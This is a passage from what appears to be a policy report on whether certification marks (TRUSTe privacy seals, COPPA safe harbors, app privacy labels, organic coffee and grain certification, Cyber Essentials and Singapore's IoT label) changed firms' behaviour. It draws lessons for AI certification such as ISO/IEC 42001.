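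Even with a clear date and scope, 19 cases at one company would not be enough to calculate an incident rate. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out, and other developers may have found similar cases without disclosing them. OpenAI publishes its cases under a voluntary framework it announced on 16 September. The Next Web notes that the reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice cover security breaches and serious harm. After the incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation traffic, which should uncover more cases even if its models behave no worse.

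The disclosures also don't show that certification worked. They could be a sign of the monitoring and openness that the standard is meant to encourage, but Forlini reports that OpenAI set up its disclosure page after a widely reported hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July. The four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September. These delays are more relevant to a management-system certificate than the number of cases, because the standard covers how a company detects and handles problems. An auditor would have good reason to ask why detection took so long, but no public account shows whether one did.

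## What did privacy seals do to the firms that carried them?

Privacy seals appeared on websites in the 1990s. Outsiders can test how a website or app handles personal data without its owner's help, so researchers have compared certified firms with others, which nobody seems to have done for AI marks. Firms with privacy seals were not clearly better, and holders of TRUSTe, the best-known seal, were worse than average.

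### How the TRUSTe seal worked

TRUSTe began issuing seals in 1997 as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2008. An applicant stated what personal data it collected and how it used that data, declared that it followed its own policy, agreed to let TRUSTe handle user complaints, and paid up to $7,999 a year. According to JD Supra, TRUSTe was supposed to review every holder annually for changes to its privacy policy or business model.

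*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) points out that some of TRUSTe's rules repeated what companies already had to do. For example, TRUSTe required them to let people unsubscribe from emails, as US law did. In TRUSTe's early days, a site only needed a privacy policy to get the seal, whatever the policy said.

The seal was still worth something to its holders. eBay showed it on its registration page, and a property website, Realty Tracker, credited it with an increase in registrations. A company could measure the benefit by showing the seal to some visitors and not to others. Hundreds of companies kept renewing. Under the decision rule given earlier, many firms had little reason to make expensive changes, because the seal was valuable and they had a good chance of passing without changing.

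### Edelman's comparison

Edelman took a list of more than 500,000 popular websites from a large US internet provider and checked which ones TRUSTe had certified. To judge their conduct, he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

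SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 others. The seal appeared on 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold it. A visitor who knew these figures, and nothing else about a site, should have trusted it less on seeing the seal.

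Certified sites might have looked worse because they were more complex, since a site with many forms and downloads can fail more tests. Edelman adjusted for each site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org, then repeated the analysis using only sites with email forms or downloads. The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness, but only about half as strongly as in the raw comparison, so complexity probably explains part of the gap.

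TRUSTe's member list also contained mistakes. In response to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that FunWebProducts, one of the worst examples, had never been certified and was listed because of a database error. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman names six near-identical sites that also seem to have been listed by mistake. If all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them would lower the rate of untrustworthy sites among certified ones to 4.7%, still almost twice the rate among the rest.

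Edelman interprets the result as adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy firms are the most eager to get a mark. He suggests that good early members gave the seal its reputation, and that worse firms then joined to profit from it before users caught on. TRUSTe's old member lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. By then it had 1,554 members, including many outside the list of popular sites. However, Edelman had to apply recent ratings to the old lists, so he could not tell whether a site had behaved differently when it joined.

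A rival seal, BBBOnline Privacy, did better, with three untrustworthy holders out of 287 (1.0%). Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and have a satisfactory complaints record. But at the average rate, about seven holders would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. None of Edelman's regression results for the seal was statistically significant. One is negative in the published table but described as positive in the text, so the sign may be a misprint.

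Checking applicants this carefully was slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the scheme to new applicants. Its "reliability" seal had lighter checks and about 50,000 members, whom Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe replied that its process was rigorous. It said about 12% of applicants failed, and every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before receiving the seal. In a comment below the reply, Carolyn Hodge of TRUSTe added that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies, while TRUSTe's was to make companies change.

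TRUSTe's figures and Edelman's can both be right. Suppose 1,000 firms apply, and SiteAdvisor would give 80 of them a bad rating. TRUSTe rejects 120 applicants, including 10 of the 80. The other 880 all make some change, and 22 of the remaining 70 bad firms stop the conduct that would have earned them the rating. That leaves 48 bad firms among 880 seal holders, or 5.5%. In this example, certification led almost a third of the bad firms that TRUSTe accepted to reform, but seal holders are still more than twice as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy.

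Nobody knows whether the real seal reformed any such firms, because TRUSTe did not say how many applicants changed what they did with data and how many only reworded a policy. Its rules also left out much of what SiteAdvisor tested. They set no limit on how many emails a site could send and, at the time, did not restrict the software it offered. Maxmoolah, a site that advertised free gifts, held the seal for more than a year. Signing up with one email address brought 485 messages a week, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses.

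To measure the seal's causal effect, Edelman would have needed to observe sites before they applied for it. TRUSTe could have measured that effect more easily, because it knew what it had asked each applicant to change.

Evidence on what happened after certification is less favourable to TRUSTe. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, and TRUSTe reported that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued for selling users' personal data. The published complaint reports may have been incomplete, since TRUSTe did not update them between June 2004 and spring 2006. Edelman's criticism itself had some effect, as Hodge said some of the companies Edelman had named were no longer in the programme.

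### Missed reviews and unscanned pages

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had failed to conduct more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it advertised. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep calling it a non-profit after 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted extra reporting duties.

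TRUSTe (2014) answered that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and all involved clients with multi-year contracts. If so, more than 10,000 reviews were due in that period. According to The New York Times (2014), TRUSTe's chief executive said that 90% of the multi-year clients had two-year contracts and so had a review every other year. Their sites carried the same seal as sites that TRUSTe had checked every year. In its case, the FTC examined what TRUSTe had promised, not whether the clients it skipped treated personal data worse.

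A later case concerned how well TRUSTe checked its clients' websites. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires US websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. The FTC treats companies as complying with COPPA if they follow the rules of an approved private certification programme, called a safe harbor. TRUSTe ran one. New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had scanned clients' websites for trackers but left out most or all of the pages for children. When it did find trackers, it accepted clients' assurances that these were legal, according to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017). TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to scan more thoroughly. Its chief executive said the investigation had focused on the period before the FTC settlement became final in March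 2015.

MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* reports that the attorney general accused four companies of letting outsiders track children on their websites. Viacom, Mattel and Jumpstart paid a total of $835,000, while Hasbro, which belonged to TRUSTe's programme, paid no fine. A developer may therefore want a certificate for protection against regulators, even if its customers never notice the mark.

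### Children's apps under test

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes, while the phone recorded which data the app read and where it sent them. Random taps cannot give a parent's consent, so any data an app sent were sent without consent. The program missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found, so the true rates of data sharing without consent are probably higher than the test measured.

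Reyes and colleagues found 237 apps that one of the seven safe harbor programmes had certified, and compared them with the full set of apps:

| What the app did | Certified apps | All apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Sent a phone number | 0% | 0.2% |
| Collected the address or name of the Wi-Fi router, which can reveal location | 6.3% | 3.0% |
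| Sent location or contact data of any kind | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Sent identifiers to services whose terms ban use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Sent personal data or identifiers without standard encryption | 32.5% | 40.0% |

About two-thirds of the certified apps also sent persistent identifiers, which let a company recognise the same device over time. COPPA allows this for some purposes, such as keeping an app running, so not every case was a violation. Reyes and colleagues conclude that certified apps were not appreciably better than the others and may have been worse. That is a fair summary, although the certified apps did better on encryption.

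Certified apps' behaviour varied considerably by certifier. Ten of the 24 apps certified by TRUSTe sent location or contact data, compared with one of the 66 certified by the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU). Without TRUSTe's apps, the share of certified apps that sent such data falls from 10.1% to 6.6%. TRUSTe's 24 apps came from only seven companies, so one company's habits could have greatly affected its result.

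This comparison, like Edelman's, does not show what certification changed. Certified developers may have used more advertising and analytics services to begin with, and may have sent even more data before certification. But certifiers should have caught some of these problems, because Reyes and colleagues found them by running the apps, which a certifier could have done before issuing a certificate.

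### What regulators have changed

In 2021 Aristotle International became the first certifier that the FTC removed from the children's programme. The FTC had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members well enough, and Aristotle withdrew when staff planned to recommend revoking its approval. MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* reports that Aristotle denied intentionally disregarding the rules. According to Mondaq, TRUSTe was still one of six approved certifiers when the FTC changed the rules in 2025.

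Since July 2025, eCFR's *Safe harbor programs* has required every certifier to publish a list of the websites and services it has certified, and to update it every six months. Reyes and colleagues had to find most of their certified apps through web searches, so a repeat of their study would now be easier and more complete. Certifiers must also send the FTC a fuller annual report, including copies of complaints about violations and descriptions of each disciplinary action. From April 2028, they must report every three years on the technology they use to assess members.

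The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains that a certifier need not report individual corrections that a company makes promptly without being disciplined. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which certifies games, had argued that having to disclose every correction would deter companies from joining. The exemption may encourage companies to cooperate, but the exempted corrections would be the best evidence that certification changes what companies do. The FTC also decided against new rules on conflicts of interest, and expects the extra reporting to help it monitor the programmes.

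### Labels that developers fill in themselves

App stores instead use privacy labels, which Apple has required since 2020 and Google since 2022. Developers themselves declare what data an app collects and why. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), a study of iPhone apps, suggested that the labels could push developers to collect less data by making their practices visible, but warned that developers might not declare those practices honestly.

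Studies have found many inaccurate privacy labels. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) ran 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and recorded their network traffic. Of the 247 apps that sent any data, 188 (76%) violated at least one of their own privacy disclosures, and the labels accounted for more violations than any other type of disclosure. The apps often sent undeclared data to advertising or analytics companies.

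Some inaccurate labels are honest mistakes. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) reviews research in which developers misunderstood the labels' terms or were unsure what to declare. Some studies found that developers also declared data they did not collect. Developers may not know everything that other companies' code does inside their apps. An outside audit could correct such mistakes if the auditor tested the app instead of reading the developer's answers.

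There is little evidence on whether labels led developers to collect less data. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed more than 1.6 million apps from July 2021 to October 2022. When developers changed a label, they tended to declare more data collection. They may have started collecting more or corrected a label that was too favourable. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same apps before and after the change. Apple and Google also require labels from all developers, so there is no obvious control group.

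### What carries over to AI marks

The most useful lesson for AI marks is that certifiers should test the product itself. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants told it about their own practices. According to New York's attorney general, it did so even when its own scans had found trackers. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could likewise miss a system that doesn't behave as the company's documents describe.

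A seal can also mislead people when its scope is unclear. A reader commenting on TRUSTe's 2006 reply quoted a former chief executive as saying that a dispute over RealNetworks fell outside the programme because the company had collected the data through its software, not its website. Visitors could not have known this from the seal. An AI company whose certificate covers only some of its products could mislead people in the same way if it advertises the certificate without saying which ones.

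Legal protection for certified firms also needs care, because a certificate from a weak programme seems to have helped Hasbro avoid a fine. Connecticut's pilot for verifying AI models gives developers less protection, because they can't use their verification as a defence against the attorney general or a state agency.

Adverse selection may be less severe for ISO/IEC 42001 than it was for TRUSTe. Edelman's explanation depends on users who trust a seal without learning who holds it. Corporate customers who ask for an AI certificate can read its scope and question the supplier, although not all will. A cheap consumer seal based on applicants' own statements would resemble TRUSTe much more closely. Even if its early holders were trustworthy, that would be little reassurance, because TRUSTe's first members were trustworthy too.

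AI systems are also harder to test from outside. Reyes and colleagues could see an app send a child's location, whereas bias in a hiring system shows up only across many cases. AI certification bodies could still copy the children's programme by publishing a list of every product they certify. Researchers could then sample certified products for testing, which they cannot do with the main international register.

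## Did organic certification change how farmers farm?

Organic certification appears to have changed how some farmers farm. The best evidence comes from coffee growers in Costa Rica and Colombia. Certification led them to use more organic fertiliser and probably fewer chemicals. The Colombian growers did not clearly earn more, and researchers have hardly measured how certification affected wildlife or water in either country. Organic inspectors failed for seven years to stop a grain fraud worth more than $120 million.

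### What the label requires

The organic label has a legal force that AI marks lack. The *National Organic Program* (2000), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a farm to have a certificate to sell its produce as "organic" unless its organic sales are $5,000 a year or less. Anyone who knowingly mislabels a product faces a civil penalty for each violation, and lying to a certification body can be a crime. A developer can call its AI "responsible" or "trustworthy" without a certificate.

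The rules also ban synthetic substances and allow natural ones, except where a national list says otherwise. Farmers must keep banned substances off their land for three years before an organic harvest, and they cannot charge the organic price during this conversion period. Farmers who never used these substances do not have to wait, so certification is cheapest for those whose practices are already closest to the organic rules.

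US certification bodies must inspect every farm each year and visit at least 5% of their clients unannounced. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/848* (2018) also requires a yearly check, normally on site, but a low-risk farm with a clean record for three years may go up to 24 months between visits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspection and testing of agricultural products* also requires US certification bodies to test samples from at least 5% of their clients each year, at their own expense. A farm may not sell a product as organic if its residue of a banned pesticide exceeds 5% of the legal limit. Test results are public unless they are part of an ongoing investigation.

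Organic farmers pay the body that certifies them, as AI companies do. But US farmers applying for certification must disclose earlier applications to other certifiers and any refusals, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

### Organic coffee in Costa Rica

Many small coffee growers in Latin America have never been able to afford chemicals, so they can get a certificate and a better price without changing much. This makes selection effects a serious risk in any study of certified farms. The economist Allen Blackman and a colleague looked for studies that avoided this problem, as he describes in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. They found 46 studies of environmental certification in developing countries, but only 11 used methods likely to give unbiased results. Two of the 11 looked at environmental effects, and neither found a significant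 benefit.

Blackman and Naranjo (2010), in *Does Eco-Certification Have Environmental Benefits?*, used data on more than 2,600 coffee farms in central Costa Rica. They used each farm's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to be certified (its propensity score), then compared certified farms with uncertified ones that had similar scores.

Certification significantly reduced the use of all three types of chemical in the data (pesticides, herbicides and chemical fertilisers) and increased the use of organic fertiliser. It had no clear effect on three other practices that organic growers are supposed to adopt: planting shade trees, planting windbreaks and protecting the soil with measures such as drainage canals.

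The Turrialba region was a good place to look for an effect because most growers there relied heavily on chemicals, so few could have qualified without changing how they farmed. Blackman and Naranjo also cite anecdotal evidence that the local organic growers' association enforced the standard strictly.

The main weakness is the small number of certified farms, roughly 26, or about 1% of the growers. Matching also accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure, and the census would not show whether a farmer dislikes pesticides for personal reasons.

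### Before and after in Colombia

Ibanez and Blackman (2015), in *Environmental and Economic Impacts of Growing Certified Organic Coffee in Colombia*, dealt with part of this problem by asking 210 growers in the Cauca region about both 1997 and 2007. None had an organic certificate in 1997, and 52 had one by 2007. They first matched certified growers with similar uncertified ones and compared their practices in 2007. They then compared how much each group had changed since 1997 (difference-in-differences), so a grower's lasting dislike of pesticides would no longer distort the result.

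The table shows the share of growers who used each practice and the estimated effects of certification in percentage points:

| Practice | Certified by 2007 (1997 → 2007) | Never certified (1997 → 2007) | Effect, 2007 only | Effect, change since 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical fertiliser | 23% → 10% | 53% → 46% | −25 to −38 | −13 (not significant) |
| Insecticide | 13% → 2% | 23% → 16% | −12 to −17 | −10 (not significant) |
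| Herbicide | 4% → 8% | 4% → 13% | 0 to −5 (not significant) | −2 (not significant) |
| Sewage disposal in fields | 52% → 15% | 46% → 32% | −9 to −20 | −26 |
| Organic fertiliser | 38% → 87% | 22% → 42% | +30 to +44 | +34 |
| Shade trees | 90% → 96% | 92% → 96% | 0 to +5 (not significant) | +3 (not significant) |

Many of these growers were close to the standard before they applied. In 1997, 77% of those who later got a certificate used no chemical fertiliser, 87% used no insecticide and 96% used no herbicide. Certification made a clear difference only in organic fertiliser and sewage, where many of them still fell short.

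The comparison for 2007 alone suggests that certification cut chemical fertiliser use by at least 25 points, but most of the gap between the two groups already existed in 1997. The estimate based on changes between 1997 and 2007 is about half as large, and its margin of error ranges from a 35-point cut to a 9-point increase. Blackman's article in Resources had listed lower use of chemical fertilisers and pesticides among the benefits in Colombia, but in their 2015 paper Ibanez and Blackman advise caution about both.

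The data have other weaknesses. Growers described in 2008 what they had done in 1997, so the "before" figures depend on memory. Certified growers also had a reason to hide any use of banned chemicals. Ibanez and Blackman left out five growers who had obtained certificates and later given them up, so the results describe those who stayed in the scheme.

A few certified growers reported using chemicals, which the standard allows occasionally if an inspector approves it in advance. Ibanez and Blackman add that inspectors generally enforce bans more strictly than requirements to adopt good practices.

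### Effects on nature and income

Neither coffee study measured water quality or wildlife, though less fertiliser and sewage in the fields should mean cleaner streams. Ibanez and Blackman describe two other studies of ecological indicators. One compared farms from eight cooperatives in Mexico, and the other compared ten organic farms in Nicaragua with ten conventional ones. Neither found differences between certified and uncertified farms. Both were small and did not match certified farms with similar uncertified ones, so they don't rule out a benefit.

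Farmers change their practices partly for the price premium. Resources puts this premium at 10 to 20% for organic coffee in the early 2010s, while the paperwork and monitoring could easily cost 5% of sales. Suppose a grower earns $1,000 from a conventional harvest. With a 15% premium and 5% of sales spent on certification, the same harvest brings in about $1,090. A grower who never used chemicals keeps all of that gain, but one whose yield falls by 8% after giving them up loses almost all of it, apart from the savings on chemicals.

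In Cauca, certified growers harvested 42% less coffee per hectare than uncertified ones and spent about a third as much on inputs such as fertiliser. Ibanez and Blackman found no significant difference in net revenue and concluded that the premium just made up for the lower yields. They had no financial data from 1997, so they could not check whether the certified farms had always been less productive.

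Research on other crops and labels has found similar results. *The effectiveness of agricultural certification in developing countries* (Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou, 2018) reviewed studies of many certification schemes, including organic ones. Certified farmers got better prices and earned more from the crops they sold, but the review found no evidence that their households' total income rose or that workers on certified farms earned higher wages. An earlier report on the review, *Effects of certification schemes for agricultural production on socio-economic outcomes*, based its quantitative results on 43 studies. Oya and colleagues also call for better-designed evaluations.

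If the premium only covers the cost of changing practices, few farmers who would have to change will seek certification. Blackman and Naranjo suggest this may be why so few growers in Turrialba were certified. Certification may therefore affect each farm that joins but make little difference across a region.

Shoppers often pay much larger premiums than these. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) gives markups from 5 or 6% for some fruit and vegetables to well over 100% for beef and other meats. A high premium rewards farmers who change, but also anyone who passes off conventional food as organic.

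### The Randy Constant fraud

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, owned a grain brokerage in Iowa. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019) reports that he sold over 11.5 million bushels of grain for at least $142 million between 2010 and 2017, and falsely marketed more than 90% of it as organic. In 2016, his sales equalled 8% of all organic soybeans grown in the United States and 7% of comparable organic corn. Most of the grain became animal feed, so shoppers across the country paid extra for "organic" meat from animals that had eaten conventional grain. A judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received sentences of between 3 and 24 months.

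Constant had certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri and told customers that his grain came from them. In fact, he had bought some of it from other growers, some came from certified fields that had been sprayed with banned chemicals, and some was organic grain mixed with conventional grain. An accomplice admitted falsely signing documents, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme*.

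The inspection system made this easier. The Counter reports that inspectors usually gave farms days or weeks' notice and that certification bodies rarely tested grain for pesticides. Other grain sellers eventually reported Constant because his prices were too low for organic crops. Mark Kastel, whose watchdog organisation helped the investigators, said the case would never have been opened without those reports.

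Certification bodies were supposed to test for residues throughout this period, but according to WholeFoods Magazine, government auditors who visited four of them in 2010 found that none did. A rule requiring tests at 5% of farms and other certified businesses each year took effect in January 2013 (Federal Register, 2012), but Constant's fraud continued until 2017. If a certification body picks 5% of its clients at random each year, a given client has a 23% chance of being tested within five years. Testing crops in a farm's fields would also not reveal that its owner was selling grain from elsewhere.

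### The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule

The US Department of Agriculture tightened the certification system in January 2023 with the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule. Inspectors must now check that the organic goods a business grew or bought account for the amount it sold. A farm that harvests 100,000 bushels of organic corn, buys none and sells 300,000 as organic would fail this check. They must also check that they can trace products back to the last certified business.

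The amended Code of Federal Regulations also requires unannounced visits. Businesses must describe how they check their suppliers and prevent fraud. Trading grain, or arranging its sale for someone else, now counts as handling it, so brokers generally need certificates. Certification bodies issue certificates through a government database, where buyers can check them.

Comparing quantities could have exposed the grain that Constant bought from other growers, unless the records were also false. It would not have exposed the grain from his sprayed fields, because spraying does not make the quantities inconsistent. In a similar Iowa case, Mark Haines concealed that he had grown grain from treated seed, which the organic rules prohibit. He received 33 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*. Surprise visits and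 laboratory tests are better at finding such violations, but the required minimum for each is still 5% of clients a year. Nobody seems to have measured whether fraud has fallen since the rule took effect.

### Could an AI mark work in the same way?

Organic inspectors have concrete things to look for, such as a container of herbicide in a shed. An AI assessor with access to a developer's records can also check, for example, whether the developer ran a bias test before release. But ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company set its own objectives, has no equivalent of the organic standards' list of banned substances. An AI standard could include more yes-or-no rules, but someone would have to keep them up to date.

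An AI system is easier to sample than a grain shipment. An assessor can give a hiring system thousands of test applications at little cost, whereas organic certification bodies have to collect crops and pay a laboratory to test them. Making sure the sample is representative is harder. Constant used his certified fields to pass off grain from elsewhere as organic, and a developer could likewise submit a specially prepared version of its system while selling customers another. Assessors could guard against this by testing the version customers use, without telling the developer when.

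Farms also change more slowly than AI systems. A farmer has to manage land organically for three years before selling the first organic harvest, and a yearly inspection can cover much of what happens between harvests. But a developer can replace a model between audits. AI marks also don't necessarily require a track record. Know Center awarded its first Austrian seal to a prototype that was still in a trial.

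It is unclear whether buyers will pay more for certified AI, because the experiments on AI labels measured what people said they would do, not what they paid. However, a large developer might need only a small premium. A coffee grower has to recover the cost of certification from one farm's harvest, while a software company can spread it across all its customers. If an audit and the necessary improvements cost €500,000 a year, a company with €100 million in annual sales could cover them by charging 0.5% more, as long as it lost no customers. A company with €2 million in sales would have to charge 25% more.

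## Have cybersecurity labels made products and firms more secure?

Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for organisations, has probably made some of its holders more secure, but much of their good record could be because firms that were already more secure are more likely to get certified. There is less evidence on labels for connected devices, such as cameras and routers. Singapore has labelled hundreds of products, but nobody seems to have measured whether makers improved them to earn the label. The American label has not reached the shops yet.

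### How Cyber Essentials works

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks, which often need little skill. To be certified, an organisation must do five things: block unnecessary connections with firewalls, run only the services its computers need, limit each staff account to what that person's job requires, stop malware from running, and install updates that fix known security flaws.

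The list is deliberately short. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helped design the scheme, asked experts which controls would stop an attacker on the internet who uses publicly known tools, and they suggested many more than five. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the centre judged each suggestion by whether it would make a tangible difference against such an attacker, and that every extra control would have made the scheme harder and more expensive for applicants.

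Cyber Essentials has two levels. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes an online self-assessment, its board signs it off, and a certification body reviews the answers and supporting documents. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five controls, but an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. The certificate lasts a year. In the 12 months to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held a certificate, and about a third of them also had Plus.

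Government contracts drove much of this growth. Since 2014, suppliers have needed the certificate for some central government work, notably contracts involving personal information or certain IT products and services. The number of certificates issued each month rose from about 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 by February 2024. Even so, only 0.2% of businesses with fewer than ten staff were certified, compared with 31% of those with 250 or more. Private buyers can create similar pressure without a government rule, as they did with SOC 2.

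### What certified organisations say they changed

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs Cyber Essentials with the NCSC, paid the research company Pye Tait to evaluate the scheme. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) is based mainly on two surveys from late 2023, one of 606 organisations that held or had previously held the certificate and one of 516 that had never held it. The researchers also interviewed 33 of the certified organisations.

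Most certified organisations thought the scheme had helped them. Of those surveyed, 85% said it had improved their understanding of security risks, and 71% said it had made the organisation take security more seriously. About three-quarters had taken steps beyond the five controls, such as training staff, buying software or hiring testers to try to break into their systems. In interviews, some said that applying for certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about, which the controls then fixed.

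But organisations also thought they would very likely have adopted the five controls without the certificate. If they were right, certification had little effect on the practices it checks. The two findings could both be true if these organisations already intended to be secure and learned from the assessment where they fell short.

Uncertified organisations claimed about as much understanding of security, and as much confidence in it, as certified ones did. DSIT attributes this to overconfidence among organisations that have never tested their security. That is plausible, given what the interviewees said about hidden weaknesses, but it means that the evaluation treats high confidence as a benefit of the scheme among certified organisations and as a probable mistake among uncertified ones. Only a technical test of both groups could show which of them had good reason to be confident.

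The researchers also recruited the two groups differently. Most certified organisations received an online link from the body that had certified them, so those that liked the scheme may have been more likely to respond. The researchers reached most of the others by telephone, and 6% of those they called took part. They adjusted the results for size and nation but could not match similar organisations across the two groups. They had considered surveying applicants before certification and again at least a year later, which would have been a better test, but chose the faster method.

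### Do certified organisations make fewer insurance claims?

Unlike surveys, insurance claims data do not rely on people's opinions. According to an NCSC review that DSIT cites, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. On the day DSIT published the evaluation, a government speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, presented a newer figure of 92% as proof that the scheme works. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, uses the 92% figure to support its claim that the scheme helps protect against almost all cyber threats. That claim is too strong, because the five controls are not designed to stop advanced, targeted attacks.

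A gap of 80% or 92% is large, but selection could explain all of it. The five controls can be very effective even if the certificate caused no one to adopt them. Such and colleagues (2015), whose work DSIT summarises, found that the controls would mitigate 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully mitigated 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly mitigated another 29%. Organisations can install the same controls without applying for a certificate, and in a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses reported having all five, far more than were certified.

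Suppose all certified firms have the controls and would have had them without certification, while only one in five uncertified firms has them. If firms without the controls make claims six times as often as firms with them, certified firms will make 80% fewer claims than uncertified firms. For a 92% gap, firms without the controls would have to claim about 15 times as often. Neither ratio is absurd if the controls work nearly as well as the vulnerability studies suggest. The insurance figures are therefore better evidence that the controls reduce claims than that certification does.

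The certificate's own effect depends on how many holders would have lacked the controls without it. Suppose firms with the controls make one claim per 100 firms a year and firms without them make six. Then 1,000 certified firms make 10 claims a year. If 300 of them adopted the controls only because of the scheme, they would otherwise have made 25 claims in total, so certification cut claims by 60%. If only 100 did, it cut claims by a third. If none did, it had no effect, even though the insurer would see the same 80% gap in all three cases.

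Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Certification includes insurance at no extra cost, and firms that did not choose their own cover may be more likely to forget that they can claim. The percentages alone do not show how many claims the insurer counted, or whether the certified and uncertified firms were similar in size and industry.

A better study is possible because Cyber Essentials, unlike the AI marks, has enough holders. Detecting a fall in the yearly claim rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 organisations in each group, by the formula given earlier, and Cyber Essentials has more than six times that many holders. The contract rule could help with selection. In the evaluation, 35% of organisations gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified, so the choice was partly the buyer's. An insurer could compare how these organisations'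 claims changed after certification with how claims changed over the same period at similar firms whose customers did not ask for a certificate.

Big companies that require their suppliers to get certified could provide similar evidence. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports about 80% fewer security incidents after the wealth manager St. James's Place did this. That is a before-and-after figure for one company, with no comparison group. In DSIT's survey, only 8% of certified organisations had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, while 57% found it too difficult to judge.

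### What a broader certificate can miss

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, resembles ISO/IEC 42001 more closely than Cyber Essentials does, because both standards lead to a management-system certificate. Of the 53 organisations in DSIT's survey that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls.

This finding is rough because it covers so few organisations that the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 55%, and because nobody checked their answers. Some may also have had good reasons for using other protections. But a company can pass an audit of its process for managing risk and still lack a basic safeguard that a narrower scheme would require, and the same is true of a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

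### Singapore's label for devices

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) has run a labelling scheme for connected consumer devices since October 2020. Unlike Cyber Essentials, it certifies products. The label shows up to four asterisks, one for each level. CSA's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets out what makers must do to reach each level:

| Level | What it requires | How assessors check |
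|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default passwords, a way to handle reports of flaws, and software updates | They review the maker's declaration and documents |
| 2 | All the mandatory requirements of a European standard for connected devices, EN 303 645 | They review the maker's declaration and documents |
| 3 | Secure design and development as well | A laboratory also scans the software for common errors, known flaws and malware |
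| 4 | Resistance to basic attacks as well | A laboratory also tries to break into the device |

At the first two levels, an approved laboratory reads the maker's evidence, such as screenshots and process charts, and CSA then reviews the laboratory's judgement. Neither level requires anyone to test the device, though a shopper who sees two asterisks might reasonably assume it had been tested.

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. CSA's *CLS(IoT) Product List* had 516 entries at about the same time, perhaps because some labels had expired or because one entry can cover several models. The public list gives each product's level, issue date and expiry date, and researchers could use it to sample labelled devices for testing.

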